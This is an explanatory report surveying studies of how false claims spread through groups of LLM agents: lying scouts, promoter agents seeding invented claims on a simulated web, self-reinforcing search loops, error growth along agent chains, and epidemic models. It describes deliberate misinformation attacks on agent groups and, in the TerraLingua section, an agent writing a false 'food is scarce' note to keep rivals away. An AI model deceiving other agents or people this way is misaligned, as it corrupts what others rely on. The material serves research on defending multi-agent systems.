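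Anthropic compared the listeners with two simple policies, one that believes everyone and one that ignores the liar once two other scouts have contradicted it. In the routing task, accuracy fell as the liar lied more often. Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%, while the weaker Sonnet models fell to 62%. Across three kinds of task, newer models recovered more of the accuracy lost by believing everyone.

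### One agent with the missing fact

Anthropic's other experiment tests for the opposite mistake. Groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two investments. The facts known to all four favour the wrong option, but individual members also hold private facts that should be enough to identify the right one. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. To choose correctly, members have to share their private facts and believe one another's.

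In 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents reached a majority for the right option about 85% of the time. Groups of every other model did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Human groups have a similar weakness. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that people spend much more time discussing facts they share than facts only one of them has.

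*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 tasks in which the relevant facts are divided among agents. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The group can rule out the bridge only by combining these two facts. Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts.

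Li and colleagues then tested whether agents were failing to share facts or failing to use them. When every agent had to disclose all its facts at the start, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 17.3% to 98.2%. So the agents could use their peers' facts, and had failed mostly because no agent mentioned those facts or asked for them.

### Scepticism and the lone agent who is right

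A more sceptical listener would have caught the lying scout sooner, but scepticism might also lead a group to dismiss the one member who knows about the dam. Anthropic argues that simply making agents more or less trusting will fix one problem and worsen the other.

HiddenBench gives some support to this. On three tasks, Li and colleagues told one of the four agents in each group to take an adversarial stance. Groups of GPT-4.1 agents improved from 23.3% to 49.2%, while groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents fell from 88.9% to 30.6%. Indiscriminate dissent helped a group that agreed too quickly but disrupted one that was already sharing its facts. Gemini's baseline varied a lot between the two experiments, so these figures can only be compared within each experiment.

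However, the conflict is limited, because agents can doubt a conclusion without doubting each fact. The lying scout contradicts other scouts about the facts, while the agent who knows about the dam disagrees only about what to do. A group can guard against both mistakes by looking for contradictions between reports and keeping its conclusion open. Li and colleagues tested a similar approach in which, for two rounds, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 80.0%, and two Gemini models also improved greatly.

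Claims that only one agent can check are the hardest to handle, and a liar who understood this would lie about things no other scout could see. Becker's warning had no significant harmful effect under voting when the extra information was true, even if only one agent had it. But those agents could compare the information with what they already knew, which scouts can't do with a private fact about a dam. The result therefore doesn't settle how the warning would affect claims that only one agent can check.

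Knowing a peer's track record could help an agent judge its claims. Zhou and colleagues had models write a profile of each peer from its history before seeing the new question. Without further training, this raised one small model's accuracy on coding questions from 50.0% to 75.7% when the peers gave only their answers. But a good record can also make a reliable peer's occasional error more believable, and a newcomer with the decisive fact has no record.

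### Do stronger models resolve the tension?

Mythos 5 did best in both of Anthropic's experiments, so better models can become both harder to fool and more willing to use facts that only one member has. But neither experiment required an agent to decide whether a single member's report, which nobody could check, was a lie or the missing fact. It is also unclear how much general ability explains the result. Anthropic says performance in the private-fact groups rises with model intelligence, but on HiddenBench neither model size nor individual accuracy reliably predicted group performance. The GPT-5 variants did no better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 67.1%.

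Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer one explanation. In their mathematical model, an agent that disagrees with the majority either says so or hides it. Let c be the probability that it hides its view and repeats the majority answer, and a the probability that it then adopts that answer privately too. Let γ be the net rate at which agents who voice their views and meet disagreement move towards the correct answer. When nearly everyone is wrong, the correct minority is multiplied each round by

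1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

The minority shrinks through silent conversion (ca) and grows through open disagreement ((1 − c)γ). It can take over only if c is below the critical value

c* = γ / (γ + a).

With the illustrative values a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, c* is about 0.55, so a correct minority can win only if agents hide fewer than about 55% of their disagreements. If a rises to 0.9, the limit drops to 40%.

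Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models by comparing what agents told the group with what they answered in a private query. Models that reason before answering hid their disagreements less often, but they were more likely to adopt the majority answer privately as well. They also tended to share evidence for their own answer and withhold evidence against it. As a result, groups of the weaker GPT-4o-mini shared the decisive facts more often than groups of reasoning models and gained more from discussion. Switching reasoning off within a model also increased the gain.

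The private answers may not reflect anything the models "believe", and the predicted link between hidden dissent and smaller gains was unclear on one of the four benchmarks. The formula also leaves out that agents share evidence, and it underestimates how often groups recover from a wrong majority, which happened when a hidden clue reached the rest of the group.

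## How agents' own writing returns to them as evidence

An agent that accepts a false claim may publish it on a web page or in a shared file. Other agents can find the claim by search, often without knowing who wrote it or why, and then repeat it on pages of their own. When the first agent searches for the claim again, it finds those pages, which look like confirmation.

### From one source to ten

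Yu and colleagues recorded a case of this with "Project Bindweed", an invented Amazon division that supposedly brought together research on drone deliveries. They told one agent in a group of six to promote the claim on a simulated web that had contained no mention of the division. Another agent, running on Claude Sonnet 5, found one article about the division in the first round and stayed uncertain because no other source mentioned it. In the next round its search returned two such articles, both from inside the group. The agent concluded that "two independent sources" confirmed the division, accepted the claim and published its own article.

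Such articles can pile up quickly. In these experiments the promoter publishes one every round, and so does every other agent that currently accepts the claim. Suppose that two of the five other agents accept it in round 1 and all five in round 2:

| Round | New articles by the promoter | New articles by other agents | Articles so far | Original sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
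| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 1 |

If nobody changed their mind, there would be 58 articles by round 10.

*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) calls the number of records that a search returns the "presentation multiplicity" and the number of distinct origins behind them the "epistemic multiplicity". A search that returned all the articles in the table would have a presentation multiplicity of ten and an epistemic multiplicity of one. Epistemic multiplicity depends on the claim, because two articles can share a measurement on one point and contain separate evidence on another. If the same text could have come from either one origin or several, no reader can work out the number of origins from the text alone.

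Confusing the two numbers can have a huge effect. Suppose a reader starts out giving the claim a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, and that an independent report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. After n independent reports,

odds after = odds before × 3ⁿ.

One report raises the probability to about 0.3%, and ten raise it to about 98%. A reader who mistakes ten copies of one report for ten separate reports therefore becomes almost certain from the evidence of a single report. The example slightly understates the value of the copies as evidence, since an agent that republishes a claim may have judged it using knowledge that the reader lacks.

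### How models weigh copies

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested whether models mistake copies of a news report for confirmation of it. Llama 3.2 accepted no claims when it saw one report or three copies from one outlet, but it accepted 71% when the copies came from three outlets. Phi4, another small model, accepted 21% with one report, 62% with three copies from one outlet and 90% with copies from three outlets. Gemini Pro's acceptance rates varied much less, at 64%, 61% and 76% respectively.

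Telling the models that the copies shared a source didn't make them count correctly. With such a note, phi4 still accepted 82% of the claims. Gemini Pro rejected all of them, including true ones, although it had accepted most claims when given a single report. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) likewise finds that an instruction about shared sources can make a model discount evidence that isn't a copy.

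### An experiment with 540 invented claims

Yu and colleagues built the fullest test of the loop so far. They used 540 false claims that put something in a category where it doesn't belong, for example by naming a seventh member of the pop group IVE. They classed 143 of the claims as highly plausible, 133 as moderately plausible, 129 as implausible but coherent, and 135 as impossible. To build the simulated web, they collected 1,618 real pages on related topics and checked that none mentioned the invented names.

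A standard run has one promoter and five other agents, all using the same model. The promoter acts alone in an opening round, and ten ordinary rounds follow. In each ordinary round, the software searches the simulated web using the claim as the query and shows every agent three results. Each agent also sees its neighbours' latest messages and its own private memory, a note of up to 300 words. It then gives its verdict on the claim, sends a message and rewrites its note.

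The layouts differ in who receives whose messages. In the first, every agent hears from every other. The second is a tree with the promoter at the top, and the third has two communities, with the promoter in one. The table shows the share of agents other than the promoter that accepted the claim in the last round. Its final column comes from a smaller test with 100 claims, in which all agents were connected but the promoter always ran on the small model Qwen3-8B.

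| Model of the other agents | All connected | Tree | Two communities | Qwen3-8B as promoter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.4% | 85.6% | 85.1% | not run |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.6% | 88.8% | 89.5% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.0% | 93.7% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 91.9% | 91.2% | 90.6% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 64.7% | 69.2% | 68.7% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 68.3% | 68.9% | 68.9% | 74.4% |
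| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 35.7% | 35.5% | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.2% | 38.9% | 33.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.3% | 50.5% | 48.3% | 30.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 88.9% | 87.7% | 73.2% |

All ten models accepted far more claims in a group than alone, where the highest acceptance rate was 9.1%. Larger models didn't reliably accept fewer claims, and within the Qwen family the smallest model accepted the fewest. Except for Opus 5, the layout made little difference to the final rate, which is unsurprising because any agent could find the promoter's articles by search, whoever its neighbours were.

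Yu and colleagues present the last column as evidence that a cheap model can mislead a more capable one. Opus 5 did accept some claims from the small promoter, but only 10.0%, compared with 47.2% when the promoter was also Opus 5. The high rates for the strongest models in the main experiment therefore seem to depend a lot on the promoter being equally strong.

Yu and colleagues tested whether agents would also act on false claims by adding a recommendation task for 260 of them. After the last round, they asked each agent to recommend three items from the relevant category, for instance three members of IVE. Depending on the model, the agents included the invented item in 15% to 76% of their answers. Letting them search again before answering lowered this only slightly, to between 13% and 73%. When agents included the item, they usually put it first. Yu and colleagues cite a similar case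 from the real web in 2026, in which paid services published promotional articles about a smart wristband that didn't exist, and several AI assistants then recommended it.

### Plausibility and group size

More plausible claims spread further. Averaged over the four Qwen models and three layouts, agents accepted claims 97.8% of the time at the most plausible level, and 96.0%, 83.9% and 82.4% of the time at successively less plausible levels. The subject mattered more, with 98.1% acceptance for claims about commerce and 72.4% for mathematics. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related effect, in which models adopt a source's error more readily when they already found that wrong answer plausible.

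The wording of the impossible claims may inflate their 82.4% acceptance rate. One of them is that a 2024 paper called *A Terminal Prime* identified the largest prime number. No such paper exists, so the claim is false, but an agent could accept that somebody wrote a bad paper without believing that a largest prime exists. In one run, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the claim, citing Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes.

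Group size had almost no effect. With one promoter, acceptance was 84.4% among five other agents and 83.4% among nine. Increasing the number of promoters from one to five raised acceptance slightly, from 84.4% to 88.5% when the number of other agents stayed at five, and from 83.4% to 89.4% when the whole group stayed at ten. These figures are for Qwen3-8B, where acceptance was already high with one promoter and had little room to increase.

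### What messages, memory and search contribute

Yu and colleagues also ran Qwen3-8B with some of its sources of information switched off.

| Information available | Acceptance |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 4.1% |
| Memory | 6.6% |
| Messages | 27.5% |
| Messages and memory | 29.8% |
| Search | 85.0% |
| Search and memory | 86.0% |
| Search and messages | 88.2% |
| All three | 84.4% |

Search alone produced the full effect. Messages alone convinced about a quarter of the agents, but they added little once agents could search. Memory alone did almost nothing, since an agent with no messages or search results has nothing false to remember. Adding memory to search and messages lowered acceptance by about four points. Perhaps the notes preserved early doubts. The Sonnet 5 agent, for example, recorded that only one source named Project Bindweed, though it eventually accepted the claim anyway.

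Stopping the convinced agents from publishing barely reduced the spread, which suggests that the loop did not drive it. Acceptance was 83.1% when only the promoter could publish, compared with 84.4% in the standard run. It was 80.4% when agents could also publish their doubts and rejections.

The promoter wrote a new article every round in all three versions, so the agents always had false pages to find. But one false page was usually enough for Qwen3-8B to accept the claim. In a separate test without any interaction, the model saw ten search results and accepted the claim 88.1% of the time when one of them was false, and at least 98% of the time when five or more were. Further copies therefore mostly reinforced a claim the model would already have accepted.

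The copies may matter more in persuading cautious models. The Sonnet 5 agent did not accept the claim about Project Bindweed after seeing one article, but accepted it after seeing two. In another run, a GPT-5.5 agent saw one article about an invented Xiaomi wristband and did not believe it. A round later, all three of its search results were about the wristband, two of them written by agents that already believed the claim, and it accepted the claim too. But these are single cases, and Yu and colleagues tested the publishing ban only on Qwen3-8B. A promoter that writes every round could also supply the second article itself.

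### After the promoter stops

In another set of runs, the promoter stopped promoting the claim from round 5. By round 10, acceptance had changed by at most 0.8 percentage points at any level of plausibility, for both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B. When the promoter continued, acceptance ended at most 2.6 points higher than when it stopped. The old articles stayed on the web, the agents kept their memories, and those that accepted the claim kept publishing, so these runs can't show which of the three sustained the belief. The articles are the most likely cause, given how much search contributed in the other tests.

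In an earlier experiment, reported in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024) found similar persistence in stored conversations. They put one compromised agent into a group chat, where it spread a false fact, and then stored the chat among 1,000 dialogues, only one of which concerned that fact. Later the ordinary agents answered questions without the chat in their context, using whatever pieces of dialogue a search returned. With ten pieces, they gave the false answer 40% to 51% of the time on one set of facts and 26% to 32% on another. They had never given it before the chat. The three models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and are long out of date, but the error returned by the same route, with the agents retrieving their own conversation and using it as a reference.

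Yu and colleagues compared two ways of preventing false beliefs with two ways of correcting them, again using Qwen3-8B. The promoter withdrew at round 5 in all of these runs.

| Measure | When it applied | Acceptance in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 84.4% |
| A reminder to judge independently and assess sources | From the start | 79.7% |
| An "official source" label on the original web pages | From the start | 83.4% |
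| One article refuting the claim | From round 6 | 57.1% |
| A platform notice to every agent that the claim is false | From round 6 | 27.8% |

The corrections named the exact claim and came from experimenters who knew it was false, while the preventive measures had to work without that knowledge, so the comparison doesn't show that correction is better than prevention in general. The labels could hardly have helped, because the original pages didn't mention the invented names and so couldn't contradict them.

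The refutation worked well for a single article against as many as 30 supporting ones. The notice worked better, probably because every agent received it directly, without having to find it among the search results. But the agents couldn't check the notice and might have trusted a false one just as readily. Even after the notice, more than a quarter of the agents accepted the claim, and for 10.9% of the claims all five did.

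### Loops without a promoter

In all these experiments an agent set out to spread something false. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, instead studied a model that keeps finding its own articles. (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of retrieved documents.) They gave a model real web pages on a question, collected ten answers, had the model expand one of them into an article, and put the article among the sources for the next round. They used questions with no single correct answer, such as who the best streamers on the video site Twitch are.

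At first GPT-5.2 gave ten different answers to that question. One original page was replaced in each round, and by round 5 all ten answers named exactly the same streamers. One streamer who had appeared in half of the original answers now appeared in all ten, and another who had appeared often was no longer in any. Nine repeats of the simulation ended with different lists, so chance strongly affected which streamers remained. Across 1,528 simulations with three families of models, 79.6% ended with the model giving essentially the same answer every time. This didn't happen in control runs without self-written articles.

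Copying mattered much more here than in Yu and colleagues' publishing test, where the promoter supplied false pages whether or not anyone copied them. Druck and Smith also found that the models cited their own articles more often than the original pages, even after allowing for quality. Answers probably converge more slowly on the real web than in the simulations, which added no new human writing. The result shows that a model's arbitrary choice can become its settled answer without anyone promoting it, although the outcome here was a narrower list of streamers rather than a false belief.

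Answers can also stay accurate while their sources become less independent. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026), a study from the search company NAVER, added AI-written articles to the real search results for 1,000 questions. When these articles made up 67% of the available pages, they filled about 80% of the top ten results, yet answer accuracy stayed at around 68% to 70%. The articles combined material from several real pages and were right more often than those pages (67% against 52%). The danger is that a reader won't know how many of the ten articles rest on the same few pages.

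When the added articles contained deliberate errors, they made up as much as 24% of the top ten results under a standard keyword ranking method, but almost none when a language model ranked the results.

### When agents read what they have written

A false page can't spread errors until it enters an agent's context. *TerraLingua* (2026) gives some idea of when this happens. It describes a simulated world in which agents look for food, reproduce and die, and can leave written notes on the ground. Agents live for at most 100 time steps, but their notes can last indefinitely. Agents read a note when they reach its square, and they can carry it away, edit it or give it to another agent.

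On average, 41% of the agents in a community read a given note, compared with 6% of agents outside it. Part of this gap results from the method, because the researchers identified communities by who had met, talked and exchanged notes. Comparing versions of the world is more informative. Where agents could write notes but never see them afterwards, they wrote 3.3 each instead of 5.3, and their notes seldom built on earlier ones. Where the notes were visible, the longest chain of notes that built on one another averaged 175. A language model inferred these chains, so the exact length is doubtful, but agents would have had many chances to copy an early mistake.

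One agent also wrote something false without a promoter's instructions. It left a note called "FoodWarning1" saying that food was scarce in the south. Its recorded reasoning was that the note would keep the others away and leave the agent a clear path.

Kozobarich reports that agents in the AI Village write onboarding guides without pointing newcomers to them, and record lessons that they later have to learn again. They can now search the Village's history, but it still isn't part of their working memory. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the software ran a search on behalf of every agent in every round, using the claim itself as the query. The experiment's acceptance rates therefore apply to agents that are almost certain to see the false page. Much of what the Village's agents get wrong probably sits unread in old documents, but the Heifer International claim was in their memory,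 so they didn't need to look for it.

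## Whether errors grow or shrink along a chain of agents

In a chain, each agent's output is the next agent's input, so an error can reach the next agent without turning up in a search. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about what happens to the error. In one, a planted error gets harder to catch at every step, while in the other, errors shrink by about a third.

### The amplification factor

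Jamshidi and colleagues summarise a chain by its amplification factor, which is the error at the end divided by the error at the start:

A = H(last agent) / H(first agent).

H measures how false or unsupported a text is, on a scale from 0 to 1. A factor above 1 means errors grew, and a factor below 1 means they shrank.

Because H is an average over the claims in a text, the factor can fall without any agent correcting anything. Suppose H is the share of claims that are false, and the first agent makes ten claims, four of them false, so H is 0.4. If the next agent deletes two of the false claims, two of the remaining eight are false, H is 0.25, and the factor is 0.25 / 0.4 = 0.625. If it instead keeps all ten claims and adds six true ones, four of the sixteen are false and the factor is again 0.625, although all four errors are still there.

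### A planted figure in a financial report

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents that answered questions about company accounts. A Researcher extracted figures from company filings, an Analyst calculated growth rates and ratios, a Writer turned these into a short narrative, and a Reviewer checked whether the narrative was consistent. Each later agent saw only the previous agent's text. For each question, software changed two or three numbers in the Researcher's output, planting 346 errors across 140 questions.

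In the paper's example, the figure for Boeing's cost of goods sold changes from $63.1 billion to a false $71.2 billion. The Analyst uses the false figure to calculate an annual rise of 8.3%, and the Writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions. The Reviewer has no filings to check this against, so it approves the report.

Singh and Pawar ran two detectors on the text at each stage. A GPT-4o judge looked for suspicious claims without seeing any sources, and a simple program compared the numbers with the correct ones. The last column of the table comes from a separate run with a different model and shows how often the planted number was still in the text.

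| Text | Judge finds the error | Program finds it | Either finds it | Planted number present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% | 96.8% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% | 92.2% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% | 60.7% |

A judge without sources can only check whether a number is plausible. Singh and Pawar gave the Researcher's text to four other models, which found between 51% and 87% of the errors. All four did better on false percentages than on false dollar amounts, which were often believable for a large company. The paper doesn't report a false-alarm rate for these judges, so some may have scored well by flagging many correct figures too.

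Singh and Pawar conclude from the falling detection rates that the chain hides errors, and that 23.7% of them survive undetected in the final report. But detection rates also fall when errors drop out of the text, and the last column suggests this happened often. Going by the planted numbers alone, the chain has an amplification factor of 60.7 / 96.8 ≈ 0.63, so errors shrank here too.

But Singh and Pawar didn't count the false claims that agents derived from planted ones, which are the most worrying part of the Boeing example. A report can omit the $71.2 billion and still contain the 8.3% rise calculated from it. The total number of false claims may therefore have grown.

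### Four states and three escape probabilities

Singh and Pawar model the chain as a Markov process, in which the next state depends only on the current one. An error starts as a raw fact, becomes a derived calculation, then part of a narrative, and is finally "invisible" in a conclusion that the Reviewer has approved.

To estimate the probabilities, they put a number-matching check at each of the three handoffs. An error "escapes" if the check doesn't flag it. The model multiplies the three escape probabilities to predict how many errors survive:

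0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106.

In the experiment, 16.2% survived. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to rounding and format changes that the checks missed, such as "$71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B".

Their own figures point to a bigger problem. The first check flagged 75.4% of the errors, and all three together flagged only 76.9%. An error that escaped the first check therefore had about a 94% chance of escaping the other two, whereas the model gives 43% (0.483 × 0.893). The later checks mostly flagged errors that the first had already flagged and the next agent had kept. Some errors are harder to match than others, and the model's four states don't distinguish between them.

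The 89.3% is also easy to misread. The width of the confidence intervals implies that Singh and Pawar calculated each rate over all 346 errors, including those that were no longer in the text. Dividing by the share of planted numbers still present gives a rough correction:

| Handoff | Flagged, of all errors | Published escape probability | Planted number still present | Escape among those present |
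|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to Analyst | 75.4% | 24.6% | 96.8% | 22% |
| Analyst to Writer | 51.7% | 48.3% | 70.2% | 26% |
| Writer to Reviewer | 10.7% | 89.3% | 24.6% | 57% |

Errors still become harder to catch once they are part of a narrative, but much less so than the published probabilities suggest. This added difficulty supports checking early, at the handoffs between agents, but the model is a poor basis for predicting whether errors survive in longer chains.

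### Three agents revising one answer

In Jamshidi and colleagues' experiments, every agent received the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own version. The questions covered ten general topics, such as photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. The researchers planted no errors, so the scores reflect mistakes the models made on their own.

| Chain | Hallucination score, first to last agent | Amplification factor | Factual accuracy, first to last agent |
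|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents (250 runs) | 0.413 to 0.345 | 0.837 | 0.795 to 0.790 |
| Three agents (250 runs) | 0.422 to 0.272 | 0.644 | 0.789 to 0.769 |

Of the individual claims followed from one agent to the next, 35.2% were classed as corrected, 19.4% as weakened, 21.3% as preserved hallucinations, 7.3% as amplified and 11.4% as deleted. Another 3.8% were "overcorrected", meaning that a true claim became distorted or disappeared.

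The main comparison has a serious confound. Each model's average exactly matches the average for one position, which means GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3-70B third. The score might have fallen because Llama's answers get good (low) scores whatever it reads beforehand.

A separate test of all six possible orders helps to distinguish the two explanations. Chains ending in Llama scored 0.263 and 0.271, those ending in DeepSeek 0.286 and 0.304, and those ending in GPT-5.3 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it answered first, so moving it from first to last place multiplies the score by roughly 0.8. Revision therefore seems to lower the score, but a good part of the fall to 0.644 probably comes from the choice of the last model.

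The study's set-up also lists chains of five and seven agents and runs with planted errors, but the paper reports no results for either. It does offer an equation for longer chains. Without its random term, the score of agent i is

hᵢ = αhᵢ₋₁ + δ,

where α is the share of the previous score that carries over and δ is the error that the question itself adds each time. If α is between 0 and 1, the score settles at δ / (1 − α), however long the chain gets.

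The published averages don't fit this pattern. They imply a score of 0.352 for the middle agent, so the score fell by 0.071 and then by 0.079. The drops should get smaller as the score approaches a floor, but fitting the equation to these three points gives an α of about 1.12. Because each step used a different model, we can't predict a seventh agent's score from these points.

### What the hallucination score measures

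The chain's factual accuracy fell slightly, though it should have risen if the chain had removed a third of its errors. With error measured as 1 minus accuracy, the amplification factor is 0.231 / 0.211, or about 1.1, so errors grew by this measure even though they shrank by the other.

The hallucination score combines a language model's judgement with an automatic comparison between each claim and a list of reference facts. The comparison measures similarity of meaning, which is a poor test of truth because a false claim like "DNA has three strands" is very close to "DNA has two strands". A true detail that isn't on the list looks unsupported, so an agent can improve the score by deleting it.

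The comparison also penalizes claims for resembling known patterns of hallucination, and under the published formula this penalty never reaches zero. A claim that matches a reference fact perfectly and is unrelated to every pattern would still score 0.25 if the two parts had equal weight. A final score of 0.272 therefore doesn't mean that 27% of the claims were false.

The scoring method also affects the result. When Jamshidi and colleagues removed five parts of their method one at a time, the final score rose to between 0.301 and 0.346. By their description, four of the five parts only evaluate the text and don't help write it.

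The three-agent chain had the lowest hallucination score of the four methods compared but also the lowest accuracy, so its ranking depends on the measure. A single agent scored 0.417 for hallucination and 0.792 for accuracy. An agent with retrieved documents scored 0.352 and 0.815, and one that reasoned step by step scored 0.398 and 0.801. The most likely explanation is that the chain's agents corrected some errors but also wrote safer, less specific answers.

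### Revising an answer and building on it

The two studies are compatible because their agents could check different things. An agent revising an answer about photosynthesis has the original question and can compare the answer with what it learned in training. Singh and Pawar's Analyst needs Boeing's costs for a particular year but never sees the filing.

Corrections also take more work when agents have built on the error. An agent revising an answer can fix a wrong date by changing one claim. In the Boeing report, an agent correcting the original error would also have to recalculate the growth rate and drop the supply-chain explanation for a rise that may never have happened.

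Access to the evidence helps only if the agent uses it. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) studies a single handoff in which the receiving agent has enough evidence to correct its peer. The receiver often switched to the peer's specific wrong answer anyway. Even when it reasoned step by step, it could cite the correct evidence and then adopt the peer's conclusion.

Developers may be able to predict whether errors will grow or shrink along a chain by testing its agents separately. *From Local Errors to System Failures* builds a model from measurements of how each agent responds to errors in its input. Across six workflows, the model's predictions of how errors would spread had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the results, compared with 0.47 for a regression that left out the individual agents. Xie and colleagues observed that agents in a plain chain adopt an error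 one at a time. Networks with branches and cycles need other models, because an agent can receive the same error from several neighbours at once.

### What long rewriting chains lose

Studies of rewriting better support the suspicion that chains make text vaguer. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed an invented news article about library renovations through 100 agents in a row, all running on Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each agent was told to share the important parts with the next one. Over 100 repeats, the article shrank from 195 words to about 50 and kept an average of 8.8 of its 26 facts.

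The city's name survived in every run. Hedged statements disappeared fastest, and half were gone after one step. Agents mostly deleted details rather than replacing them with false ones, partly because the instruction encourages cutting.

Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. The text then reached a short form that later agents passed on nearly unchanged. If agents had kept dropping facts at the early rate of about 5% per step, almost nothing would have remained by step 100. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model that suits this kind of process better than Singh and Pawar's four states. It treats the sentence itself as the state, so the next rewrite depends only on the state and the language model's randomness.

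In a second experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara started with ten texts about artificial sweeteners that made the same points with different degrees of certainty. The texts were 4.8 points apart on a ten-point scale of assertiveness at the start and 0.6 points apart after 100 steps. Tentative texts became firmer and overconfident ones milder, so a reader at the end of such a chain can no longer tell speculation from an established result. People who read these final texts found them more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts.

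*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports an older test. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed articles, and GPT-3.5 rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with humour. After each rewrite, another copy of GPT-3.5 answered the questions from the new text and GPT-4 marked the answers. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

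Wrong answers rose from 4% to more than 40%, an amplification factor of over ten. The factor is so large mainly because few answers were wrong at the start. If the chain had started at 80% correct and lost answers at the same rate, it would have ended at about 50%, a factor of only 2.5. The test also doesn't distinguish facts that a rewrite contradicted from facts it left out, and GPT-3.5 is long out of date.

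Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025) ran longer chains in *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, with GPT-4o playing 21 personas, such as a young parent, a religious leader and a medical expert. Ten news articles each went through 30 rewrites. After each rewrite, a language-model auditor checked how many of ten factual questions the text still answered correctly. The researchers averaged the number of lost answers over the whole chain and called an average of up to 1 a "factual error", up to 3 a "lie" and anything higher "propaganda".

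| Personas in the chain | Factual error | Lie | Propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same one throughout | 47 | 97 | 66 |
| A random mixture | 13 | 18 | 179 |

These labels are misleading, because an article that omits four of the ten facts but contains nothing false would count as propaganda. Many of the losses also resulted from the agents' prompts. The left-wing persona's prompt, for example, included instructions to prioritise social justice and highlight economic inequality, so the agent was following them when it changed the article's emphasis. Chains of medical experts or neutral news agencies lost fewer than two answers on average, while chains of young parents lost 5.5.

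Mixed chains probably did worse because each agent saw only the latest version. No persona could appear more than twice in a chain of 30, so every mixed chain had at least 15 different personas, and a fact reached the end only if all of them kept it. A careful journalist late in the chain could not restore what a lifestyle influencer had cut earlier.

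## Epidemic models of false-belief spread

In a one-way chain, an agent reads claims only from the agents before it. Most agent populations have loops, so an agent can read a claim from several others, pass it on, and later read it again from agents it has convinced. Diseases spread through groups in a similar way, and epidemiologists have a simple test for whether one case will grow into an outbreak. Several researchers have adapted this test to agents.

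### The susceptible-infected-recovered model

The standard epidemic model, which dates from 1927, divides N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infected, and R who have recovered and are immune. Let b be the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and δ the rate at which infected people recover. The groups then change as follows:

dS/dt = −bSI/N, dI/dt = bSI/N − δI, dR/dt = δI.

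At the start, nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and dI/dt is about (b − δ)I. Infections therefore grow only if b is greater than δ, or equivalently if b/δ is above 1. This ratio is the basic reproduction number, R₀, which is how many people one early case infects before recovering.

*Integrating Persuasion Theory into the Epidemiological Modelling of Health Misinformation Spread* (Sikosana, Maudsley-Barton and Ajao, 2026) fitted equations of this form to false claims about COVID-19 on Twitter. Its estimates were 0.204 for b and 0.139 for δ, so R₀ was about 1.5. At those rates, just over half of users would eventually share the misinformation, but only about 6% would be sharing it at the peak.

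The parts of the model translate to agents roughly as follows:

| Epidemic | Agent population |
|---|---|
| Susceptible person | Agent that hasn't adopted the claim |
| Infected person | Agent that asserts the claim or relies on it |
| Contact | Message or file that enters another agent's context |
| Recovery | Dropping the claim after a check or a correction, or by forgetting it |
| Immunity | A remembered correction that prevents the agent from adopting the claim again |

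The equations assume that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. This describes agents poorly, because they often have fixed rules about who reads whose messages.

### A model with a network

Xie and colleagues replace the uniform mixing with a network. As before, sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted a particular false claim in round t. Their equation for the next round is

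sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t))].

Here aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j's output and 0 if it doesn't. β is the probability that reading one agent that holds the claim leads the reader to adopt it in that round. δ is the probability that an agent holding the claim drops it. ∏ⱼ is the product over all agents j.

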